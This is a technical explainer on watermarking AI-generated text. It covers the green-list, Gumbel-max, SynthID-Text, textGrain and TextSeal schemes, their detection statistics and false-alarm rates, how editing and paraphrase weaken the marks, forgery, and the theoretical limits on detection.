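# Watermarking AI-Generated Text and Media

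## How a hidden mark is written into text and read back

A watermark for AI output is a signal hidden from readers that a generator adds to its output so that a detector can recognise it later. In text, the signal is in the choice of words. It can't be detected from a single word, but over a few hundred words, certain ones appear more often than expected by chance, and a program with the right key can count the excess. Google has marked the text of its Gemini models since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026, when the marking requirement in the European Union's AI Act took effect.

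*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's scheme, compares watermarking with other ways to identify machine-written text. A company can store everything its model writes and search the archive for a suspect text, but this means keeping every user's conversations. It can also train a classifier to guess from style. This needs no cooperation from the generator's operator, but it works poorly on unfamiliar material and may wrongly flag some people, such as non-native speakers, more often than others. A watermark doesn't require an archive or depend on differences in style, but the generator's operator must switch it on, and a detector built for one model's mark won't detect text from another.

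The simplest kind of watermark, called zero-bit, shows only whether a particular system was involved. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a user number or a timestamp. Most multi-bit schemes build on a zero-bit one.

### Tokens, probabilities and the key

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

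The number of plausible tokens in that draw varies widely. Dozens could follow "The weather today is", but after "Barack" almost all the probability is on "Obama". Entropy measures this variation and is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when only one is.

An operator adds the watermark when the sampler draws each token. The sampler already picks at random, so the operator can influence that choice without retraining the model. The influence has to be reproducible later, so the operator uses a secret key, a number that fixes the watermark's pattern. A pseudorandom function takes the key and the preceding tokens and returns numbers that look random to anyone without the key but are always the same for the same inputs. The detector can therefore rebuild the pattern from the text and the key, without running the model.

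### The green list

Much of the later work descends from a scheme by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a University of Maryland paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning gave Kirchenbauer and colleagues an Outstanding Paper award for it that year. With a secret key, each step of writing goes like this:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
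2. A pseudorandom function turns the preceding token and the key into a seed.
3. The seed drives a random split of the whole vocabulary. A share γ (gamma) of the tokens becomes the green list and the rest the red list.
4. The program adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
5. The softmax turns the altered logits into probabilities, and the sampler draws a token.

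The new token then seeds the next split. A word that is green after "the" may be red after "a", so readers have no fixed set of favoured words to notice. The seed can also depend on several preceding tokens. If it depends on only one, someone who collects enough output can reconstruct the lists by counting which words tend to follow which, but with five, changing a single word reshuffles the lists for the next five positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested two or three for this simple form of the rule.

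An earlier, harder version of the rule never lets the sampler draw a red token. This makes detection almost trivial. With half the vocabulary red, an ordinary writer uses a red token about every other time, so the chance of avoiding them for T tokens is 1/2^T, or about one in 4,000 for a dozen tokens. But "Obama" will be red after "Barack" half the time, and the model then has to write something else. The soft rule, with its finite δ, avoids most of this damage.

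Adding δ to a green token's logit changes the output more when the model is uncertain than when it is nearly sure of a red token. The addition multiplies the green token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. If a green token and a red one are tied at 50% each, the green one rises to 7.4 / (7.4 + 1), or about 88%. If the green token has a probability of only 0.1% and the red token "Obama" has the rest, the green one rises to about 0.7%, and the model still writes "Obama" more than 99 times in 100.

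The rule doesn't change forced choices, so they carry no evidence of the watermark. Suppose γ = 0.5 and every choice in a text is a tie between two tokens. Both tokens are green a quarter of the time, and both are red a quarter of the time. In the remaining half of cases, the green token is chosen 88% of the time, so about 69% of the tokens in the text are green. The figure would be 88% if the probability were spread thinly over thousands of tokens at each choice, and 50%, the same as for a human writer, if every token were certain. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that auditors who probe a model from outside for an undisclosed watermark also have to test at a point where the model's choice is uncertain.

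Kirchenbauer and colleagues made the relation exact with a quantity they called spike entropy:

S = Σ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability of token k, and m is a constant that depends on γ and δ (about 0.76 for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2). S is close to 1 when the probability is widely spread and smallest when one token has all of it. They proved that the expected number of green tokens is at least

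T · S · γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

At these settings, the fraction on the right equals 0.88, the ceiling just found. When one token is certain, S falls to 0.57 and multiplying it by that fraction gives exactly 0.5, which leaves no signal.

Code, tables, quotations and short factual answers all lie toward that end, and ordinary prose may increasingly do so too. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human ratings can lower entropy further. The same δ may well leave a fainter mark in a newer model's output.

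### Counting green tokens

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and checks whether the token that stands there is on it. Call the number of green tokens G and the number of tokens T. The hypothesis to knock down is that whoever wrote the text knew nothing of the lists. In that case each token is a coin toss that comes up green with probability γ. One toss has mean γ and variance γ(1−γ). Over T independent tosses both add up, so G should lie around γT with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test statistic is the excess over the mean, counted in standard deviations:

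z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 140 of them green, and γ = 0.5. An unmarked text of that length should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.07. The excess of 40 gives z = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7. The p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least this high by chance, is about 8 in a billion.

For a given green share, z grows with the square root of T, so a text of only fifty tokens with the same 70% green gives z ≈ 2.8. Even a text whose tokens are all green needs 16 tokens to reach z = 4 when γ is 0.5.

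A detector reports a text as marked when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly used z > 4, which at 200 tokens means more than 128 green ones. In theory, the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts wrongly reported as marked, is then about 3 in 100,000. Whether that is strict enough depends on how rare marked texts are among those tested. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) considers a million documents, of which one in a thousand is marked. A detector that finds 90% of the marked documents and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% correctly flags 900 documents and wrongly flags 999. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, it would wrongly flag only about 30. Because the chance that a flagged text is unmarked depends on how common marked texts are, a p-value of 8 in a billion is not the probability that a human wrote the text.

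All of this assumes that the tosses are independent, but repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it is green every time, so in an article that uses the name thirty times, one lucky toss is counted thirty times. To correct for this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues preferred to count each distinct pair of tokens only once.

### The 2023 experiment

For their main experiment they used OPT-1.3B, an openly available model with 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by the standards of 2026. They cut news-like web texts short, had the model continue them for about 200 tokens, and kept the original human endings for comparison. Each setting had roughly 500 continuations. The detection rate is the share of marked texts that the detector found:

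| γ | δ | Detection rate at z > 4 | Detection rate at z > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 100% | 99.8% |

With δ = 2 the stricter threshold costs almost nothing. With δ = 1 it loses about a quarter of all marked texts.

No human text crossed either threshold in these runs. The false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 comes from the formula, and 500 texts are too few to confirm it, since zero errors in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

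At γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the average continuation had 159.5 green tokens, above the 142.2 that the theorem guarantees for text of that entropy. The texts that the detector missed were mostly low-entropy. When the researchers set aside the quarter of the continuations with the lowest spike entropy, the detector caught all 375 that remained. One missed text continued an Australian sports report that the model had evidently memorised. The model reproduced the player's quotation word for word both with and without the watermark, and the watermarked version scored z = −1.13.

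### Marks that carry a message

Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023), in *Advancing Beyond Identification*, estimate that identifying a user by a five-character username takes at least 35 bits. Their method makes a small change to the green-list scheme to carry a message of many bits. The seed also picks a position in the message, and the bit at that position decides which part of the vocabulary gets the bonus δ, with one list for a 0 and another for a 1. The decoder works out which position each token encodes, counts how many of that position's tokens fall in each list, and reads the bit from the list with the higher count.

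Adding a message does not make the wording any worse, because δ and the size of the favoured list are unchanged, but it leaves little evidence for each bit. If each position carries one bit, a 32-bit message in a 200-token text has about six tokens per bit. Detection also becomes less reliable. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Yoo and colleagues detected 98% of marked texts with no message and 91% with a 32-bit message. The decoder always picks the list that contains more of the text's tokens, which raises the scores of unmarked human text too.

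One wrong bit can identify the wrong user. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier scheme, BiMark, on 32-bit messages in 200 tokens. BiMark recovered 93.2% of the bits but only 20.8% of the complete messages. The paper's own scheme lets each token carry evidence for several bits and adds an error-correcting code, redundant bits that let the decoder repair mistakes. It recovered 89.8% of the messages.

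Hidden messages are harder to recover after the text is edited. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) put 32-bit messages into texts of 250 to 350 tokens using seven schemes, including one of their own. After 10% of the words were changed, almost no messages could be recovered in full with any scheme. Park and colleagues report 86% recovery after replacing 10% of the words with synonyms, but their messages were half as long and used a coding method that Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues did not test. A short message may therefore survive light editing, but a full username hidden in a few paragraphs probably won't.

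Gloaguen and colleagues also criticize how the field measures accuracy. A typical decoder returns a message from any text, even if it has no watermark, and most published accuracy figures come only from watermarked text. Their decoder attaches a p-value to each bit, so it can also report that there is no message.

### What the bias does to the wording

Wherever the choice of next word is open, the green list slightly changes what the model writes, often by swapping one synonym for another. Quality suffers at moderate entropy, where the model prefers one word but not overwhelmingly. For example, if the model gives a better word 75% and a weaker one 25%, and only the weaker one is green, δ = 2 cuts the better word's probability to 29%.

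Watermarking's effect on the quality of a whole text is harder to judge, partly because researchers disagree about which measure to use. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model (lower is supposed to be better), and found that stronger watermarks generally raised it. *Mark My Words* (2023), a benchmark of watermarking schemes, rejects perplexity because it favours repetitive text. *WaterMax* (2024) keeps it as one of only two reliable measures, arguing that it moves consistently with the strength of the watermark. But perplexity can do that and still be a poor measure of writing quality. An example in the appendix to Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 2023 paper supports the objection about repetition. Given a list of restaurants to continue, the watermarked model repeated "Haley's, 77" over and over, and the result scored a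 perplexity of 1.48, close to the best possible value of 1.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark's effect on accuracy by putting 50,000 trivia questions to two other models, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 37.4% to 33.6% for Google's FLAN-UL2 and from 29.6% to 25.9% for BigScience's BLOOMZ. They regarded this as something of a worst case, since the answers were only five to ten tokens long and the models always took the top-scoring token, so the watermark could only leave the first choice unchanged or replace it. The average z stayed below 0.5, too low for the watermark to be usable.

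Repeatedly changing the key doesn't cancel out the bias either. In the earlier example of a word with a 75% chance and a rival with 25%, the first word's chance averages about 69% over all four ways of colouring the two. Over many keys, the green list shifts probability from more likely words to less likely ones. Google's scheme for Gemini uses a distortion-free sampling method, which keeps that average at 75%.

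## Text watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

The green list changes the model's probabilities before the sampler draws a token. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI leave the probabilities unchanged and use the key to replace some of the sampler's random numbers.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked this out in autumn 2022, while he was at OpenAI. He writes in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that it was the first proposal he knows of for watermarking a language model. He never published a paper about it, because other researchers had absorbed the idea and moved on by the time he started writing one.

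### The Gumbel-max rule

In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Suppose it gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. Under Aaronson's rule, now known as Gumbel-max, a pseudorandom function gives each candidate token a number R between 0 and 1. The sampler writes the token with the largest value of

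R^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. If "grey" gets R = 0.5 and "overcast" gets 0.7, the values are about 0.32 and 0.41, and the sampler writes "overcast".

The exponent penalizes unlikely tokens by exactly the amount needed to preserve the model's original probabilities. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the rule as a race in which each token runs a lane of length −ln R at speed p, and the first to finish gets written. The lane lengths follow an exponential distribution, so each token's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. Over many keys, "overcast" therefore wins 40% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

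Winning tokens tend to have a high R, so the detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). The sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text. "Overcast", at R = 0.7, contributes 1.2.

Once the key is fixed, the rule leaves no randomness, so a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer word for word. The companies' schemes restore some ordinary randomness, which weakens the signal.

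### Tournament sampling in Gemini

Google's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, draws several candidates with ordinary random numbers and uses the key only to choose among them. One round goes like this:

1. The sampler draws two candidates from the model's probabilities. They may be the same word.
2. A pseudorandom function of the key and the preceding tokens gives every token a score of 0 or 1.
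3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

With "grey" at 0.6 and "overcast" at 0.4, there are four equally likely cases:

| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Chance that "overcast" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

In the first case "overcast" loses only if both draws are "grey", which has a probability of 0.6² = 0.36. In the second it wins only if both draws are "overcast", which has a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. Its chance of winning averages 0.40 over the four cases, so the round is distortion-free. The round still leaves evidence, because the winner's score averages 0.62, while a word that someone chose without the key would average 0.5.

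One round gives only a weak signal, so the winners go on to further rounds, each with its own set of scores. If "overcast" has the better score in the first two rounds, its chance rises from 0.40 to 0.64 and then to 0.87. Each round leaves less uncertainty about which token will win. Thirty rounds would need more than a billion candidates, but the program can calculate each round's effect directly instead of drawing them. If q is the total probability of the tokens that score 1, a round multiplies the probability of each of those tokens by 2 − q and of every other token by 1 − q. The detector averages the scores over all tokens and rounds and checks how far the average lies above 0.5.

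SynthID-Text goes back to ordinary sampling when the last few tokens have already appeared together in the text. Otherwise, the same tokens would produce the same scores, and the text would lean towards the same next word each time. Using ordinary sampling there weakens the watermark signal somewhat, especially in code. In long reasoning traces, Sander and colleagues found that 16% of positions in answers to general questions followed three tokens that had already occurred together, compared with 34% in programming tasks.

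Google tested the watermark on live traffic by giving some Gemini users a watermarked model and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over nearly 20 million responses, with and without the mark. Dathathri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. In a controlled study, raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. The watermark added minimal delay because the arithmetic for the rounds is small compared with the model's own work on each token. Thumbs ratings are a coarse measure of writing quality, but with this many responses even a small drop in satisfaction would probably have shown up.

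### Claude

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text, using its own key. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings that flatten, sharpen or cut off the model's probabilities.

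The watermark covers text from these models, including output that customers get through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. European law prompted it, but Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company has no durable way yet to limit it by region.

The technology blogger John Gruber doubted that a company could hide a detectable signal in word choice without affecting the meaning of the prose. Aaronson replied that the sampler picks one of many possible texts, so there is no original for the watermark to damage. His reply is right about any single answer from a distortion-free scheme. Gruber's objection applies better to the green list, which favours weaker words on average.

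Anthropic says that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures of its own and relies on Google's. It says the mark will be faint when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, because only the corrections can carry it and there may be too few of them to detect. A translation carries the mark throughout, because Claude chooses every word. A positive result therefore means that Claude probably wrote or edited the text, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it.

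Anthropic expects code to carry less of the watermark than prose. Aaronson is more optimistic because code still leaves choices open, such as variable names, spacing and whether to write a+b or b+a. Measurements by Sander and colleagues suggest that code does carry a signal, but a much weaker one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected SynthID-Text in 89% of 200-token answers to general questions, but in only 50% of 256-token solutions to Python exercises.

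Anthropic's detector was in private preview in December 2026, open to organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own output.

### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it used one. Hendrik Kirchner, a colleague of Aaronson's at OpenAI, implemented and tested the Gumbel-max scheme. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a watermark and its detector had been ready for about a year and that the company was divided over releasing them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text. Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leaders also feared customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark. OpenAI's public objections, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking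 method for detecting AI-generated text*, were that bad actors could get around the watermark and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers.

Where the law requires every competitor to watermark text, the commercial objection no longer applies. On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain for eligible users of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the European Union. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that developers anywhere can turn it on for certain models, but that it is off by default. OpenAI says it is starting regionally to learn from real use. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

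### The entropy budget

textGrain puts an explicit limit on how far the key may determine the text. The limit is a fraction β (beta) of each token's entropy. At β = 0 the key has no influence and there is no watermark. A higher β gives a stronger mark, but repeated answers to one question become more alike.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the procedure. At each step the key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with pseudorandom numbers, with one row for each block and a number of columns. The program then works out how probable each block should be under each column. It favours blocks with high numbers, subject to two constraints:

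- Averaged over the columns, every block keeps the probability that the model gave it.
- Knowing the column removes at most the fraction β of the token's entropy.

The key determines a column, and the sampler uses fresh random numbers to draw a block and then a token from that block. To detect the mark, a program rebuilds the table, looks up the number for each token's block and column, and adds up scores much as in Gumbel-max.

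A table with two columns, one favouring "grey" and the other "overcast", shows the effect of the budget. If the words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the choice between them has 0.97 bits of entropy. With β = 0.5, the program can raise "overcast" to about 77% in its own column but must lower it to about 3% in the other to keep the average at 40%. With β = 0.25, the two figures are about 67% and 13%, which leaves the choice more random and gives the detector less evidence. No distortion-free scheme can avoid this trade-off, because Sander and colleagues proved that such a scheme can't extract more evidence from a token than the entropy its key removes.

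OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) of unedited psychology text and about 95% of 400-token passages, according to Rijo. The target false-positive rate was 1%. The detection rate was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the wording is less flexible.

A theorem by Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee suggests that watermarks in such text are harder to detect with textGrain than with Gumbel-max. It applies to texts in which the model is nearly certain of every token. In a text of n tokens, a Gumbel-max mark can remain detectable even if the combined probability of all tokens other than the most likely one shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, that probability can shrink only about as fast as 1/√n. At 10,000 tokens, those expressions equal 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, though the theorem concerns rates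 of growth and doesn't give exact cut-offs. Letting the number of columns grow with the length of the text narrows the gap and can close it.

### Detection, variety and speed

Meta has two schemes, TextSeal and TextSeal2. TextSeal avoids repetitive answers by tossing a coin at each token to choose between two keys for the Gumbel-max rule. The detector has no record of the coin tosses, so it averages the scores from both keys. Averaging halves the signal but reduces the random variation only by a factor of √2. TextSeal2 merges the two keys into one and blends the resulting numbers with fresh noise, so the detector can score every token with the merged key.

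Sander and colleagues compared the schemes at equal variety, which they measured by how much the answers to one question overlapped under a fixed key. They also tested them with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model. A small model drafts several tokens, the large one checks them all at once, and the program keeps the acceptable ones and replaces the first that fails. The table gives the share of 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, that each detector found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

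| Scheme | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain, with OpenAI's own speculative method | – | 84% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

Under ordinary decoding, the top three are within the margin of error of one another. The large differences under speculative decoding come mostly from the replacement tokens. A rejected draft token has already won a race on the keyed numbers, and rerunning that race would distort the probabilities, so the other schemes switch to a second key for the replacement, which dilutes the signal. TextSeal2 keeps the same key and runs a second race on what remains of each lane after the first. The second race is fair because, with exponential lane lengths, the remainders are as random as new lanes.

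OpenAI's own method preserves most of textGrain's signal but accepts fewer drafts, which reduces the number of tokens produced per round by 5%. The table calculation also adds 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in Meta's version of textGrain, or 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a stripped-down version. TextSeal2 stays within 0.9% of the speed of ordinary sampling if the computer prepares the keyed numbers while the model is running.

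Meta is evaluating its own product here, and it had to rebuild textGrain from OpenAI's technical report because the code isn't public, so its settings may differ from OpenAI's. Rijo notes that in OpenAI's own comparisons, textGrain matched or beat the alternatives tested, including SynthID-Text. OpenAI published no figures for those comparisons. Meta's results without speculative decoding are mixed enough to be believable. On 100-token answers, TextSeal2 led textGrain by 11 percentage points with one model, tied with it on a second and trailed by 5 points on a third.

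### False alarms

All these detection rates depend on the detector keeping to its stated false-positive rate. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, checked this on unmarked text from 12 collections, using 1,000 keys for each scheme and a target rate of 1%.

The usual formulas guarantee the false-alarm rate only on average over keys, but a company picks one key and uses it on everything. If 90% of keys never raised a false alarm and the other 10% flagged a tenth of all human text, the average would be 1%, but a company with an unlucky key would have a rate of 10%. A key is unlucky when common phrases happen to score high under it. The actual spread was narrower for textGrain. Its average stayed near 1%, and in the worst collection 4.5% of keys had a rate above 1.5%.

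SynthID-Text did much worse with one of its two detectors. The simpler detector, which averages scores, performed about as well as textGrain's. The Bayesian detector learns how to weigh the scores, and no formula gives its false-positive rate, so its operator must set the threshold by testing on unmarked text. Dao and colleagues set the threshold using web pages. The false-positive rate then kept to 1% on other pages from the same collection, but on Python code it exceeded 1.5% with every key, and with the average key the detector flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples. They suspect that Google uses this detector, since the *Nature* article concentrates on it, but Google hasn't published the details.

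For detectors that do have a formula, Dao and colleagues propose a stricter false-positive threshold of 0.0025% instead of 1%. If the average false-positive rate over keys is no higher than 0.0025%, at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%. At 1,000 tokens, the stricter threshold left textGrain's detection rate at 99.9% and lowered that of SynthID-Text's simple detector from 97.8% to 93.4%, with larger drops for short passages.

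The share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare marked texts are. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts and finds 80% of marked ones, as OpenAI's does at 200 tokens, and someone runs it on 1,000 texts. If 100 are marked, it finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so about nine flags in ten are correct. If only 10 are marked, it finds 8 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of its flags are false. If those 990 were Python samples and the detector flagged a third of them, there would be 330 false alarms.

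## Removal, forgery and the limits that can be proved

A token's score depends on the key and usually on the tokens just before it, so replacing one token usually weakens the watermark in several places. The new token was chosen without the key, so it is as likely to score low as high. The next few tokens are unchanged, but the detector checks them against the wrong pattern because the context that seeded their scores has changed.

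For the green list, the loss is easy to estimate. If the seed uses the three preceding tokens, a token still counts as evidence only if it and those three all survive. When an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, that happens with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The 200-token text from the earlier example, with 140 green tokens, had a z of 5.7. After such editing it would average about 1.8:

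| Tokens replaced | One green list throughout | Seed from one preceding token | Seed from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that using one green list throughout makes the watermark harder to remove by editing but easier to reverse-engineer. Real edits also tend to cluster, leaving longer stretches of text intact, so the same number of changed words may weaken the watermark less than the table suggests.

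Rijo reports that the detection rate also fell steeply in OpenAI's tests of textGrain, to 17% after 25% of the words were changed, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic says that its watermark survives light editing and that a complete rewrite removes it. Nemecek and colleagues find this consistent with published tests of SynthID-Text, but nobody outside the company can check it on Claude. Anthropic's claim also doesn't cover edits between these two extremes, such as the 25% change after which OpenAI's detector missed most texts.

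Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out how much of a watermark must survive editing for it to be detected. They treat an edited text as a mixture in which each token keeps its link to the key with some probability. In open-ended prose, that probability can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of tokens, before detection becomes impossible. This holds for both textGrain and Gumbel-max. At 400 tokens 1/√n is 5%, but the result describes how the limit changes with text length and doesn't set a cut-off.

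In predictable text, textGrain with a fixed number of columns is harder to detect than Gumbel-max even before editing, and detection also requires a larger share of its tokens to keep their link to the key. Editing predictable text, such as a mathematical answer, should therefore reduce textGrain's detectability more.

### Why paraphrase tests disagree

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tested the green-list watermark on news articles. They had OPT models write watermarked continuations of about 300 tokens from the openings of 1,000 articles, and used the articles' real continuations as the human-written comparison. Other language models then reworded the watermarked texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one rewording by a paraphrasing model reduced the detection rate for the larger OPT model from 99.8% to 80.7%, while one rewording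 by a small chat model reduced it to 54.6%. After five rounds it was below 20%.

A distortion-free scheme did no better. Its detection rate on text from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 98.8% to 53.2% after one round and to 26.4% after five.

The rewording did some harm to the text. Human raters judged 20 of the marked passages and their rewordings on a five-point scale. With the paraphrasing model, 70% of the rewordings scored 4 or 5 for keeping the content, but a 4 allowed minor factual differences, and only about a third scored 5. Such differences may not matter in a social media post, but they could in a news report or a medical text.

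Kirchenbauer and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a 2023 follow-up to their first paper. They found that long texts stayed detectable after paraphrasing. Paraphrases often leave some strings of words intact, and in a long text these can add up to enough evidence to detect the watermark.

The same watermarking scheme under the same editing can look nearly useless or fairly robust, depending on the length of the text and the detector's threshold. In the example with a three-token seed and a quarter of the tokens replaced, z averages 1.8. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% needs z > 2.3 and would find roughly 30% of such texts, while one that needs z > 4 would find about 1%. If the texts were 800 tokens long instead of 200, the average z would double to 3.6, and the two detectors would find about 89% and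 34%. Sadasivan and colleagues saw the effect of shorter texts when repeated rewording of marked passages of 50 or 100 tokens left their detector no better than chance.

Phan and colleagues argue that a robustness claim must also specify what was done to the text before detection, because a test on untouched output measures only the best case. Claims about removal need the same scrutiny. After Anthropic's announcement, a tool advertised as removing the watermark from Claude's text received more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, but Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked.

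### Forgery and unforgeable schemes

Researchers have also forged marks, producing text that a detector wrongly attributed to the watermarked model. A forger could make a company appear responsible for abusive text, or make a person's own work look machine-written. Making a mark more robust doesn't prevent forgery and can make it easier, because a detector that tolerates edits must also accept altered versions of what the model wrote.

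Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, constructed a scheme with two guarantees against this:

- **Unforgeability:** an adversary can't produce a text that the detector flags unless it is close to something the model really wrote.
- **Recoverability:** when the detector flags a text, it also identifies the original output that the text came from.

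The scheme starts from digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a private key can compute for a message but anyone with the matching public key can check. Normally the check fails if a single character of the message changes. Lin and colleagues combine signatures with property-preserving hashes, short digests that can be compared to tell whether two longer messages are close. The check then succeeds for messages close to a signed one and fails for those far from every signed one.

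These guarantees depend on secure signatures and hashes, and on a narrow definition of "close". Lin and colleagues measure closeness by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. Substituting a few words leaves a text close to the original, but inserting one word at the start shifts every word after it, so the two texts can count as far apart. The proof therefore covers substitutions but not insertions, deletions or free paraphrase.

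A small substitution can also reverse the meaning. If someone changes "safe" to "unsafe" in a genuine answer, the detector may still flag the text, and unforgeability permits this because the text is still close to the original. Recoverability helps because whoever runs the detector can compare the flagged text with what the model wrote.

### The bound on telling two kinds of text apart

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on every possible detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI-generated and human-written text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of texts. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most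 TV.

The limit applies to the detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

At a false-positive rate of x, the curve can be no higher than x + TV, and never higher than 1. This rules out a triangle in the upper left corner of the plot, with two sides of length 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that from the whole square gives

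AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text is 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. A detector can find 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the TV is at least 0.89.

How much this bound rules out depends on which distributions are compared. TV may be small between human writing and the output of an unmarked model that imitates it well, and a detector that judges by style is then unreliable. If one of the distributions is watermarked text, TV can be close to 1, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge, and the bound rules out almost nothing. The bound matters for watermarks after paraphrasing, when it compares a model's rewordings of a passage with people's. If those are nearly alike, a detector that still catches the model's versions must flag people's at nearly the same rate.

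Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models improve, but their evidence is weak. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and found that output from larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, was closer to human web text. Grouping tokens can lower the measured distance but can't raise it, so the true distance could be much larger and need not shrink in the same way.

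Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector may have more than one sample. Suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%. Their TV is 0.2, and a single toss of each gives an AUROC of 0.60. If the detector instead counts heads in 100 tosses of each, the AUROC rises to about 0.998. For any two sources that differ at all, the TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, agrees with this reply and calls the original conclusion pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of the texts.

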